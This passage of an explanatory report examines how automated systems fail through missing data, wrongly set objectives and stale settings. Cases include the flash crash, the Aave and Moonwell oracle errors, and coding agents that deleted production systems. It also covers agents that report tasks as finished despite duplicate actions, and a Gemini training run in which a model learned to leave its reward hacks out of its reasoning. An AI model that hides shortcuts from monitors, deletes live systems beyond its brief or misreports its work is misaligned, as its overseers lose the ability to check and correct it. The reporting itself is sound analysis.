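The comparison works only if the readings come from a source that does not share the fault, such as the exchange's or the blockchain's own records. The program must also account for anything else that changes the balance between the two readings. Anyone could send tokens to Lobstar Wilde's wallet, so a gift that arrived during a purchase would have looked like part of the purchase. Looking up the individual transaction avoids this problem.

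### Missing values read as zero

A silent default is a value that a program fills in when the real one is missing, without raising an error. Silent defaults are common in ordinary software. For example, a program that adds up past sales from an empty list gets zero, whether nobody has sold anything or the list failed to load. When the program subtracts this total from the order to find what is left to sell, it treats the whole order as unsold in both cases.

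Marking a number as missing does not always help. Many programming languages have a special value for this, called NaN ("not a number"), and treat a comparison such as "NaN is at least 500" as false. If the number of shares sold is recorded as NaN, a program that is set to stop when that number is at least the number ordered will never stop.

The harm depends on what the system assumes when a record of its actions is missing. If a trading program treats a missing sales record as "nothing sold yet", it sells too much. If it treats the record as "everything sold", it stops, and the customer complains about an unfinished order. The second error is usually less harmful, but stopping is not safe everywhere. An automated car that loses its speed reading, for example, still has to do something. A better design stores "unknown" separately from zero and specifies in advance how the system should respond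 to an unknown value.

The same fault contributed to the loss of a production database in February 2026. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the data-engineering community DataTalks.Club, was using the AI coding agent Claude Code to reorganise the community's cloud systems. The agent worked with Terraform, a rule-based tool that builds servers and databases from a written description. Terraform records what it has already built in a "state file" and builds anything in the description that the file does not list. The agent could not find this file. As petermccannstrain explains in *Tools Give Models Hands*, Terraform therefore treated the existing systems as though they did not exist, and it built duplicates.

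In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev (alexeyondata) writes that during the clean-up, the agent unpacked an archive and replaced the current state file with an older one. He did not notice, and he let the agent run Terraform's "destroy" command, thinking it would remove only the duplicates. The older file covered the live systems, so Terraform deleted those. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*, the deletion erased 2.5 years of records and the snapshots Grigorev had counted on as backups. Amazon's support staff helped restore the data within about a day.

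### Agents that repeat their own actions

AI agents regularly lose track of their own actions when they restart. Many frameworks save an agent's progress at checkpoints so that it can resume after a crash. Restoring a checkpoint removes the agent's record of anything it did afterward, such as sending an email, but doesn't undo those actions. *ACRFence* (2026) surveyed 12 major agent frameworks and found none that ensures an action runs exactly once. Some repeat an action when they resume. Compacting an agent's context can cause a milder loss without any crash. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes how the agent then has to work out from what remains what it had intended and what it had already established.

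An ordinary programming error can have the same effect. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied agents that write and run code in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps. If an agent's code adds an item to a shopping cart, creates an address and then fails while placing the order, the first two actions have already taken effect. In 13,988 recorded runs, 1,897 pieces of code failed after at least one such action. In 70.6% of these cases, the agent rewrote the code and issued the actions again.

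Repeating an action is sometimes harmless, so the researchers examined a sample of 200 failures in detail. They estimate that 24.6% of recoveries from a half-finished action caused harm that remained at the end of the run, with an uncertainty range of 15.6% to 34.4%. Two thirds of the harmful recoveries duplicated something. The rest deleted the user's data or made a new error, such as ordering the wrong product. Nearly all the confirmed cases come from one shopping app, and more than half come from a single model, GPT-OSS-20B, so the rate for other agents may be quite different.

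Agents can also lose track when a network connection fails. If a request to charge a customer times out, the service may or may not have made the charge. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models in 25,930 runs on simulated services for billing, email and similar tasks. When the action had taken effect and only the confirmation was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they checked whether it had taken effect before trying again. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes software that does this check automatically for any model.

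Checking whether the first request took effect does not prevent duplicates if that request is still in transit. The agent finds nothing and sends a second request, and then both take effect. In this situation, the same six models produced duplicates in 56% of runs, with rates ranging from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. When the network delivered a single request twice, duplicates occurred in 74% of runs. The agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that contained a duplicate.

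Li proves that no amount of checking can solve this without a known limit on how long a request may be delayed. The first request may never arrive, or it may arrive late, and every check gives the same result in both cases until it arrives. An agent that always finishes the task when the first request is lost must eventually send it again. If the request is only late but the delay is long enough, the agent will also resend it and create a duplicate.

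Waiting before checking helps if the maximum delay is short and known. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a rule to wait two minutes before checking avoided duplicates and still finished the task in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour did so in only 84% of runs. Surprisingly, agents did better with no way to check than with an unreliable one. When they could not look up the result, they usually asked a human operator and duplicated 13% of actions, compared with about 30% when they could.

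The more dependable remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent attaches to a request. The service carries out a request with a given key at most once, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the original result. When Li made keys available for every action, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Agents resent 432 delayed requests under the same key, and none led to a duplicate. The remaining errors came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key on the second attempt.

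In a small trial of 17 cases, Trofimov and Novikov found no clear benefit from keys, because the model, again GPT-OSS-20B, kept generating new ones for the same action. This is a reason for the software around the model to assign and keep the key. Deriving the key from the content of the request is not enough, since two identical requests can both be legitimate. For instance, an agent that has emptied a shopping cart may need to add the same product again.

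Keys also protect only against repetition. Lobstar Wilde sent its tokens in a single valid transfer, which a key would not have stopped.

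## How does a wrongly set objective produce a wrong action?

Fresh data and a complete record of past actions do not help a system whose owner gave it the wrong objective. The mistake usually takes one of four forms.

- The owner leaves out a condition. A company sets a program to save money by switching off every server that has been idle for an hour. The program also switches off the standby servers, which are idle because they are waiting to take over when others fail.
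- The owner relies on a proxy that parts from the goal once somebody pursues it. French-colonial Hanoi tried to get rid of its rats by paying a bounty for each tail. As *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) recounts, rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.
- The owner enters a wrong unit or parameter. Someone who wants €500 worth of shares types 500 into a field that counts shares. At €50 a share, the program buys €25,000 worth.
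- The target was right once. An advertising program pays up to €2 per click because one click in twenty leads to a sale that earns €50, which makes a click worth €2.50. Later only one click in fifty leads to a sale, so a click is worth €1, but the program goes on paying €2 thousands of times an hour.

Anyone who compares the setting with the intention can see that the unit is wrong or the bid is outdated. Mistakes involving proxies or missing conditions are harder to spot because the same setting may have worked well for years.

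### Why proxies fail under pressure

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later split this effect, known as Goodhart's law, into four mechanisms, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) and *Embedded Agency* (2019) summarise.

Regressional Goodhart arises because a proxy measures the goal imperfectly. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Let the proxy be *u* = *U* + *e*, where *U* is the true value of an option and *e* is an error unrelated to it. Options that score high on *u* tend to have both a high *U* and a lucky *e*. If *U* and *e* follow bell curves centred on zero, then

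expected *U*, given *u* = *u* × var(*U*) / (var(*U*) + var(*e*))

where var is the variance, a measure of spread. With equal variances, a trade that scores €10 above average is really worth about €5 above average. The owner earns less than the scores promised, but the trade with the highest score is still the best choice.

That reassurance relies on errors following a bell curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how common very large errors are. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the proxy further doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Suppose that no trade can really earn more than €10, but one price in 100,000 is corrupt and makes a trade look €1,000 better than it is. A program that picks the best-looking of a hundred trades will encounter a corrupt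 price in about one search in a thousand. A program that searches a million trades will encounter about ten corrupt prices each time and choose one of those trades, so the larger search gives the worse result.

In extremal Goodhart, the proxy tracks the goal in the usual range but not outside it. For example, heavy trading in a share usually means there are many buyers, but in a panic it may not. *Embedded Agency* considers this harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because the system's behaviour changes sharply, often with little warning.

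Causal Goodhart occurs when a proxy is correlated with a goal but does not cause it. For example, two traders who pass the same shares back and forth raise the trading volume without adding any real buyers. In adversarial Goodhart, other people game the proxy, as the rat catchers did.

### When the objective leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies objectives that cover only part of what the owner values. In the model, resources are limited and the owner values *L* separate attributes, but the objective includes only some of them. The paper gives necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimising any such objective indefinitely makes the owner's overall utility arbitrarily low.

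In a hypothetical example, a company has 10 units of computing power to divide between its website's speed, *a*, and security, *b*. The value to the company is ln *a* + ln *b*, so each extra unit given to either adds less than the one before, and leaving either with none would be ruinous. The company sets a program to maximise speed.

| Speed, *a* (the program's objective) | Security, *b* | Value to the company |
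|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.61 |

At first the program makes the company better off, so anyone who judged it by its early results would approve. After the midpoint, each further gain in speed reduces security by enough to outweigh the benefit, and the resulting loss can grow without limit.

This result depends on three assumptions. If speed and security did not compete for the same computing power, increasing one would not reduce the other. If the company valued only the sum *a* + *b*, the value would stay at 10 whatever the program did. And if the program stopped at *a* = 6, the company would lose very little value. An incomplete objective is therefore most dangerous when what it omits uses the same resources, losing it does severe harm, and the system keeps increasing what it was told to increase.

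Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the owner can get a better result by making the objective refer to the full state of the world or by updating it over time. Updating works only if the owner is quick enough. A program that shifts 0.1 units ten times a second would take the company from the best row of the table to a negative value in five seconds.

Even a small reward for the wrong thing can be enough to produce a wrong action. In the central example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can reach a goal worth *M*, after which it spends a long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. On the way, it passes through a state that is useful only as a step towards the goal. If the designer rewards this intermediate state with *M*/20 per time step, the agent earns the most by staying there forever. If a full round to the goal takes 100 steps, for instance,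 it earns an average of *M*/100 per step, a fifth of what the agent earns by staying in the intermediate state.

### The sell program of 6 May 2010

The best-known case of a missing condition is the flash crash. Staff of the SEC and the CFTC, the US futures regulator, investigated it, and their findings appear on the CFTC's page *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the central passages and analyzes every trade in the market where the fall began.

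US markets were already nervous that day because of economic news from Europe. At 2:32 p.m. a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. It wanted to protect its shares against a further fall. The program was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time".

At that rate, the market had to trade 75,000 / 0.09, or about 833,000 contracts, before the program finished. On the three previous days, the market traded an average of 2.4 million contracts per 405-minute session. At that pace, the sale would have taken about two hours and twenty minutes. On 6 May it took about twenty minutes, because volume rose sharply and the program sped up with it.

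The 9% rule uses trading volume as a proxy for how much the market can absorb. During the crash, volume no longer indicated this, because volume per minute was nearly eight times higher than earlier in the day while buyers were disappearing. By 2:45:28 p.m., standing orders to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then, and the price had fallen 5.1% in under fourteen minutes. A five-second trading pause ended the fall, and the price recovered within another 23 minutes. In the meantime, the disruption had spread to individual shares and funds, where more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40 p.m.

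The program's own sales also counted towards the volume it was following. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) reads the staff report as a story of feedback, in which selling raised volume and higher volume sped up the selling. A simple formula gives the strength of this effect. Let *S* be the program's sales in one minute, *B* the volume that has nothing to do with them, and *r* the number of times that traders resell each of its contracts within the minute:

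sales in the next minute = 0.09 × (*B* + (1 + *r*) × *S*)

If *r* = 10, the last term is 0.99 × *S*. If the program sells 1,000 contracts, they are resold 10,000 times, so total volume is 11,000 contracts, and 9% of that is 990. The program's own sales would then sustain its pace with almost no other trading.

The ten resales are an illustration, and the true number was probably much lower. In a chain of eleven trades from the program to a final buyer, the ten resellers each buy once and sell once, so they account for 20 of the 22 sides, or 91%. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, high-frequency traders and market makers, who habitually resell within minutes, accounted for only about 38% of volume that day. Other traders also resold, and the share may have been higher in the worst minutes. Still, the feedback probably only added to a rise in volume that had other causes.

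### How far the program was to blame

CME Group, the exchange that runs the E-mini market, rejected the emphasis on this one seller. In a statement the day after the staff report came out, it pointed out that the 75,000 contracts made up 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program ran (CME Group, 2010). The program accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and it sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising. The seller, which the press identified as the fund company Waddell & Reed, similarly said in a statement carried by FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* that the market normally absorbs trades of that size easily.

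Both had an interest in the answer, and their arguments differ in strength. A share of just under 9% only reflects the program's setting. A share below 5% in the worst minutes can be expected when volume is rising fast, because the program was targeting 9% of the previous minute's volume. If volume doubles from one minute to the next, 9% of the old figure is 4.5% of the new one.

The sales during the recovery are stronger evidence. The staff's figures imply that the program sold about 40,000 contracts after the low point. Since the whole sale took about twenty minutes, the program must have sold more than twice as fast during the recovery as during the fall, yet the price rose. Selling at that pace was clearly not enough to cause a crash by itself.

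Kyle and Obizhaeva (2012), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, also find the sale too small to explain the fall. Their model, which estimates how far sales of different sizes move prices in different markets, predicts a fall of 0.61%, but the actual fall was 5.12%. They estimate that sales this large should occur several times a year, and hardly any cause a crash. They conjecture that speed made the difference, because other sellers usually spread such a sale over a longer time.

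Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts available at each price just before the price moved. The market's usual intermediaries could not have absorbed the sale. The later journal version of the paper found that these firms never held more than 6,000 contracts combined. Near the bottom, investors who were cutting their holdings sold 10,000 to 20,000 contracts a minute, far more than the program's average of about 2,600 a minute during the fall.

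In another paper called *The Flash Crash* (2019), Menkveld and Yueshen offer what they call suggestive evidence of a different problem, that traders who normally keep prices in line by buying in one market and selling in another had stopped doing so. A large seller in a single market then depends on the buyers in that market alone, which can be extremely expensive. Menkveld and Yueshen also found that half of the program's orders were market orders, which trade at once at the best price available. This contradicts the data company Nanex, which had argued that the program only posted offers and waited for buyers. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit", and later research supports that.

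The criticism of the objective still holds. The program kept selling into a market with almost no buyers because its rule took no account of them. A price limit 2% below the starting price would have stopped the selling as prices fell. But it would also have left the fund company partly unprotected on a day of falling prices, and a company in that position may reasonably choose to sell at any price. The lack of a minimum duration is harder to defend. The 9% rule would have spread the sale over more than two hours on an ordinary day, but the company had no safeguard for a day when the sale went faster.

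### Trading programs trained only for profit

An objective can go wrong even when nobody has written a flawed rule. In reinforcement learning, the owner supplies only a reward. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tested what trading programs learn when the reward is their own profit.

The study started with a mathematical model of a market in which several speculators have private information about what an asset is worth. Each speculator profits from this information, but large orders reveal it by moving the price. If all of them trade cautiously, the information stays valuable for longer and they earn more together. But each is tempted to trade more than the others, and this competition normally lowers their profits.

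Dou and colleagues then replaced the speculators with learning programs and let them trade with each other over and over. The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate of the long-run profit from each action in each situation and adjusts it after every round. As Dou and colleagues set it out in their slides, program *i* tries to solve

*V*ᵢ(*s*) = max over *x* of { E[*u*ᵢ | *s*, *x*] + ρ × E[*V*ᵢ(*s*′) | *s*, *x*] }

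Here *s* is the current situation, *x* the size of the order, *u*ᵢ the profit in this round and *s*′ the next situation. The factor ρ, which is below 1, sets how much future profit counts. The formula includes neither the other traders' profits nor a duty to compete. The programs could not communicate, yet they settled on cautious trading and kept their profits above the competitive level.

Programs can sustain this restraint with a price-trigger strategy. Each program trades cautiously while the price looks normal and aggressively for a while after an unusual price, which suggests that another program has stopped trading cautiously. Suppose each program earns €10 a round when all are cautious and €6 when they compete openly. A program that trades aggressively while the others are cautious earns €15 once, €5 more than usual, but loses €40 if ten rounds of competition follow. A program that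 gives enough weight to future profit will learn to trade cautiously.

Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, compared the programs' behaviour with this strategy and with an experience-based equilibrium, in which each program relies on estimates from its own experience. These estimates can stay wrong about orders the program rarely tries. Programs might then trade cautiously without any threat of retaliation, because they have never learned that larger orders would be profitable.

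Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", which ordinarily means a secret agreement with a hint of wrongdoing. The objection is fair as a point about language, since Dou and colleagues themselves rule out "agreement, communication, or intent". It also matters for the law, which may have trouble punishing conduct that nobody agreed on. But other investors pay for the higher profits whatever the behaviour is called.

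A more serious limitation is that the evidence comes from a simulation with a simple learning method. The Dutch regulator's survey of trading firms, described earlier, found no reinforcement learning in use in 2022. Whether the objective is wrongly set is also debatable, since a firm that wants only profit gets what it asked for. It is wrongly set if the firm also wants to compete fairly and assumes its program will do so.

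### The Gemini training error

A training signal can also affect something its designers meant to leave alone. In October 2026 Google published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* and a summary by Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts applied by accident to the model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. A shortcut, or "reward hack", is a way to collect the reward without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that returns the expected test answers without computing them.

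The designers wanted fewer shortcuts, but the penalty also applied to the model's reasoning, so the model could avoid it either by not taking shortcuts or by not writing about them. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while features of the answers that are typical of shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the same period.

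Anyone who judged the run by the model's reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. But if the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as the typical features did, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the first run, but weaker evidence that it caused the rise in shortcuts, which may have had other causes. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

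### Goals given in words

People usually give AI agents their objectives in ordinary language. An instruction such as "fix this problem" leaves out nearly all the conditions that matter, and the person giving it relies on the agent to fill them in. A colleague would know, without being told, that the repair must not take the service offline for half a day.

In mid-December 2025, engineers at AWS let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to a system that customers use. The Standard's *Amazon's cloud unit hit by at least two outages involving AI tools*, which relays a Financial Times investigation, reports that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Deleting and rebuilding a faulty system is a normal repair in cloud computing, where tools such as Terraform can recreate it, but it is a poor choice when customers are using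 the system. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* quotes one of the Financial Times's four unnamed sources, who called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon disputes the newspaper's explanation. It attributes the interruption to "user error", not AI, saying that someone had given a role the wrong permissions. It argues that the same thing could have happened with any other tool or by hand. Amazon also says that the incident affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers contacted it about the interruption. It calls the report of a second outage at AWS entirely false.

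The two accounts are compatible on the main point. Amazon is right that narrower permissions would have prevented the outage, since the agent would have been unable to delete the environment, but this does not explain why the agent chose to delete it. Neither side has published the instruction, so outsiders cannot tell whether the engineers left out an important condition or the agent ignored one.

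The Financial Times also reported, according to The Decoder, that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. These permissions are less risky when an engineer uses them directly, because an engineer knows many unwritten conditions and usually works slowly enough to reconsider. Amazon has since required peer review for access to live systems, which gives a second person a chance to notice a missing condition.

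## How do old data and a wrong setting combine? The Aave liquidations of March 2026

On 10 March 2026, borrowers at Aave, a lending service on the Ethereum blockchain, lost about $1 million because of an outdated number combined with a wrongly set one. The outdated number had done no visible harm for more than a year. The wrongly set number was new, and it would have been right if the other had been up to date.

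### Lending, liquidation and price oracles

Aave is a lending protocol, a set of programs on a blockchain that lend out cryptocurrency without a bank. A borrower first deposits collateral, which is cryptocurrency worth more than the loan. The protocol cannot pursue anyone who fails to repay, so it relies on the collateral alone and tracks the safety of each loan with a health factor:

health factor = collateral value × liquidation threshold / debt

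The liquidation threshold is the share of the collateral's value that the debt may reach before the loan can be liquidated. With collateral worth $10,000, a threshold of 80% and a debt of $7,000, the health factor is 8,000 / 7,000, or 1.14. If the collateral falls to $8,500, the health factor drops to 0.97. When it is below 1, anyone may liquidate the loan by repaying debt on the borrower's behalf and taking collateral of the same value plus a bonus. Automated programs compete to do this within seconds.

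Programs on a blockchain cannot look up market prices themselves, so they rely on a service called a price oracle to supply them. Aave calculates the health factor from whatever price the oracle supplies, so a wrong price can trigger a liquidation just as a real fall in the market price can.

### A cap that needed regular updates

The collateral was wstETH, a token issued by Lido. Holders of ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency, can earn rewards by locking it up to help run the network. One wstETH represents a slowly growing amount of this locked-up ether, about 1.229 ETH in March 2026. Aave prices wstETH by multiplying this exchange rate by the price of ETH, according to BGD Labs' *BGD. Correlated-asset price oracle*.

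An attacker who managed to inflate the exchange rate could borrow against value that did not exist. BGD Labs, a development company that worked for Aave, therefore designed a cap on the rate, known as CAPO. Chaos Labs (2025), in *[ARFC] Dynamic Calibration of CAPO Parameters via Risk Oracles*, gives the formula:

highest allowed rate = stored rate + growth per second × (time now − stored time)

growth per second = stored rate × yearly growth limit / seconds in a year

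If the actual rate is above the highest allowed rate, Aave uses the highest allowed rate instead. The growth limit is well above the token's real growth, so the longer nobody updates the cap, the further it rises above the market rate and the less it protects. BGD Labs advised an update every month or two, but nobody updated the cap for wstETH for over a year.

Chaos Labs, a risk-management company that also worked for Aave, proposed in July 2025 to automate the updates, and it gave this drift as a reason. The program that applies them is called a Risk Agent, but nothing published about it mentions a language model. Aave DAO's *[ARFC] Chaos Risk Agents* describes software that checks each update against fixed rules, such as a minimum delay and a maximum step. (The Aave DAO is the body of token holders who vote on changes to the protocol.)

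### The update of 10 March

Chaos Labs' first *Post-Mortem* (2026) sets out how the agent's update went wrong:

1. Chaos Labs' software looked up the exchange rate of seven days earlier, 1.2282, as the new stored rate. Using a week-old value makes it harder for a brief manipulation to get into the cap.
2. The existing stored rate was 1.1572, so it had to rise by 6.1%. As a protection against bad updates, the program on the blockchain allowed a rise of only 3% every 3 days. The stored rate therefore went up to 1.1572 × 1.03 = 1.1919.
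3. No such limit applied to the stored time, which moved in full to 3 March.
4. The formula now treated 1.1919 as the rate on 3 March and added seven days of permitted growth. At 8.72% a year, the limit that Chaos Labs had once recommended for wstETH, this adds 0.0020 and gives the reported cap of 1.1939.
5. The actual rate was about 1.229. Because this was above the cap, Aave priced wstETH at 1.1939 ETH, about 2.85% too low.

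The update raised the stored rate, but the price fell because moving the stored time forward removed more than a year of accumulated growth allowance. The small rise in the stored rate did not make up for this loss.

The table shows what the cap would have been for other combinations with the same growth limit. The actual exchange rate was last 1.1919 around the end of January 2025.

| Stored rate | Stored time | Cap on 10 March 2026 | Compared with the actual rate |
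|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1919 | 3 March 2026 (what happened) | 1.1939 | 2.85% below |
| 1.1919 | End of January 2025 (a matching time) | about 1.31 | about 6% above |
| 1.2282 | 3 March 2026 (what Chaos Labs intended) | 1.2303 | 0.1% above |

An old rate stored with its original date gives a loose cap, which is a weakness only during an attack. When LlamaRisk (2026), another risk-management group working for Aave, reviewed the caps in April, Aave's stored wstETH rate on the Polygon blockchain was still 1.1571, from February 2024. The resulting cap was 13.8% above the actual rate, so it could not have caused a liquidation. The damage on Ethereum came from an old rate stored with a new date. In the terms used for wrongly set objectives, the update lacked the condition that the stored time should move only as far as the stored rate can follow.

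At 3% per step, the stored rate needed three steps to reach its target of 1.2282, because two steps would have raised it only to 1.2277. With three days between steps, this would have taken six days. The second step would have lifted the cap slightly above the market, so without intervention the price would have been wrong for three days. Chaos Labs' original proposal had a limit of 5% every 14 days. One such step would have left the cap about 1% too low, which would have endangered far fewer loans but for much longer.

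### Why an error of 2.85% was enough

The borrowers had used a setting called E-Mode, in which Aave allows larger loans when the collateral and the debt normally move together. A typical user deposits wstETH, borrows ETH, buys more wstETH with it and repeats this to earn rewards on far more than their own money. If the price of ETH crashes, the collateral and the debt lose value together. The value of wstETH in ETH rises by nearly 3% a year and hardly ever falls, so such a borrower needs only a very thin margin. The error of 10 March understated that value by about a year's growth.

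Suppose someone has 100 wstETH as collateral and owes 115 ETH, with a liquidation threshold of 95%. At a rate of 1.229, the collateral is worth 122.9 ETH and the health factor is 1.015. At 1.1939, the collateral is worth 119.4 ETH and the health factor is 0.986, so the loan can be liquidated. Only 7.9 of the 122.9 ETH are the borrower's own money, and the pricing error understates that amount by 3.5 ETH. Any loan with a health factor below about 1.03 was at risk.

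According to LlamaRisk's *wstETH Chaos Labs Risk Oracle Failure* (2026), the oracle's wstETH price fell from $2,534.76 to $2,462.77 from one block to the next, while its ETH price did not change. The first liquidations came in the same block. Within about two minutes, 47 liquidations took 10,938 wstETH from 34 accounts. All 34 accounts had a health factor above 1 in the block before the update.

The wrong price also made each liquidation more expensive for the borrower, because it determines how much collateral the liquidator receives:

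collateral taken = debt repaid × (price of ETH / price of wstETH) × 1.01

The factor of 1.01 is the 1% bonus. For every 100 ETH of debt repaid, liquidators received 84.6 wstETH, which was worth about 104 ETH. One of the four extra ETH was the normal bonus, and the other three came from the wrong price. Across all the liquidations, LlamaRisk puts the bonuses at $266,989 and the excess collateral at $760,806.

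Aave incurred no bad debt, meaning debt left after its collateral is gone, because the liquidators had repaid the loans. The borrowers bore the loss, and the DAO then decided to reimburse them in full. TokenLogic (2026), in *[Direct To AIP] wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement*, put the refunds at about 513 ETH. After recovering some of the money from others who had profited, the DAO expected to pay about 317 ETH itself, or roughly $650,000 at the price on the day of the error.

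### Edge case or design flaw?

Chaos Labs and LlamaRisk agree on the mismatch but not on what kind of fault it was. Chaos Labs called it a configuration problem and said the design of the cap and of its own software was sound. In a later reply in the same forum discussion, it described a "narrow edge case". The wstETH rate normally changes by 0.06% to 0.08% a week, so a required rise of 6.1% can only follow long neglect. The company accepted responsibility for operating the oracle that produced the update.

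LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* (2026) replied that the 3% limit was a fixed and known property of the program and that Chaos Labs' software should have accounted for it. The same inputs would produce the same error every time, so a simulation on a copy of the blockchain would have revealed it. A simple comparison of the new cap with the current rate would also have revealed it. The update was the agent's first and came about two hours after the DAO's authorisation took effect.

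Chaos Labs is right that monthly updates would have prevented the error. But the agent took over numbers that people had neglected, and that neglect was a reason for building it. LlamaRisk's April review lists seven other assets on Ethereum that the agent was due to manage, and their stored rates needed to rise by 5.4% to 6.7%. A first update by the same method would have set the cap too low for all seven. It is hard to call this an edge case when it applied to so many of the agent's assets on its first day.

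Rekt's *Aave*, an anonymous article, relays a report that the software had computed a similar mismatch about a month earlier, when the agent was not yet connected. If that is true, somebody could have found the fault in the records before it did any damage.

LlamaRisk has an interest in the dispute too, since it used the incident to ask for the power to co-sign such updates. It had supported the automation in 2025. Its review noted that a cap set too low would undervalue collateral, but discussed this as a limit on borrowing and did not mention liquidations. LlamaRisk also had no access to Chaos Labs' code, so it could judge the software only by the updates that reached the blockchain.

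Forum members asked whether Aave could pause liquidations whenever the price dropped abnormally. Chaos Labs objected that the cap must be able to fall below the current rate to reject a manipulated one. This is a fair objection to a general pause, but in a manipulation the exchange rate jumps above the cap, whereas on 10 March the rate stayed the same and an update lowered the cap. A check applied only to updates can distinguish the two cases, and Chaos Labs said it would add one. It also planned to calculate a stored time that matches the stored rate whenever the limit prevents a full update.

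Outdated settings remained common at Aave after the incident. LlamaRisk's April review proposed new values for 21 caps whose stored rates were between 118 and 810 days old. As an emergency measure, Chaos Labs had also limited wstETH borrowing to a single token, and proposed restoring the old limits once the price was right again. In June, LlamaRisk (2026) found the emergency limits still in place.

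### Moonwell's missing multiplication

Three weeks before the Aave error, on 15 February, a much larger pricing error hit Moonwell, a smaller lending protocol. It involved cbETH, a Coinbase token that works much like wstETH and was worth about 1.12 ETH. A correct oracle would have multiplied 1.12 by the dollar price of ETH to get about $2,200. After an update to Moonwell's oracles, this multiplication was missing, and the protocol treated the exchange rate of 1.12 as a price of $1.12, so the error came from a wrong unit rather than outdated information.

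According to Moonwell's own report, quoted in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, the error wiped out most or all of many borrowers' cbETH collateral. Liquidators could take a token worth $2,200 by repaying about a dollar of debt. They took 1,096 cbETH, worth some $2.4 million, for little more than $1,000. Other users deposited a small amount of collateral, borrowed cbETH at the false price, and had no reason to return it.

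Moonwell ended up with $1.78 million of bad debt. At Aave, the liquidators had repaid about 96% of the collateral's actual value, which was enough to cover the loans. At Moonwell they repaid only about 0.05%, so most of the debt remained, with no collateral to back it. The Cryptonomist's *Moonwell recovery plan proposes $2.68M cbETH compensation and governance shake-up on Base* (2026) reports that about 181 borrowers also lost a net $2.68 million.

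### What part did AI-written code play?

Moonwell calculated its prices with ordinary rule-based code, but an AI model had helped write the update. The record of the code change lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author with a human developer. OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026) therefore lists the case as an AI incident, in a summary marked as AI-generated.

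The co-author line does not show who left out the multiplication. Rekt's *Moonwell*, another anonymous article, lists Claude's contributions as mainly technical checks and some tidying up. Nothing on the list concerns the price formula, yet the article asserts that the AI made the error. One of the checks tested whether the price was above zero, and $1.12 passes that test.

Claude evidently missed the mistake, and so did everyone else. According to Rekt, GitHub's AI reviewer Copilot commented on the code, people reviewed it, and 99.1% of the votes cast by Moonwell's token holders were in favour. Mikko Ohtamaa of Trading Strategy argued that automated tests catch such errors whoever writes the code, and that Moonwell had no test for whether a price was plausible. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* reports that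 the security auditor who first drew attention to Claude's part later softened his criticism and said that even senior developers could have made the same mistake.

The missing test is the better-supported explanation for the loss, because a test would have stopped the update whether Claude or the developer had made the error. Moonwell could have added one after November 2025, when one of its oracles valued a similar token at about 1.65 million ETH, which led to $3.7 million of bad debt.

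### A small error and a large one

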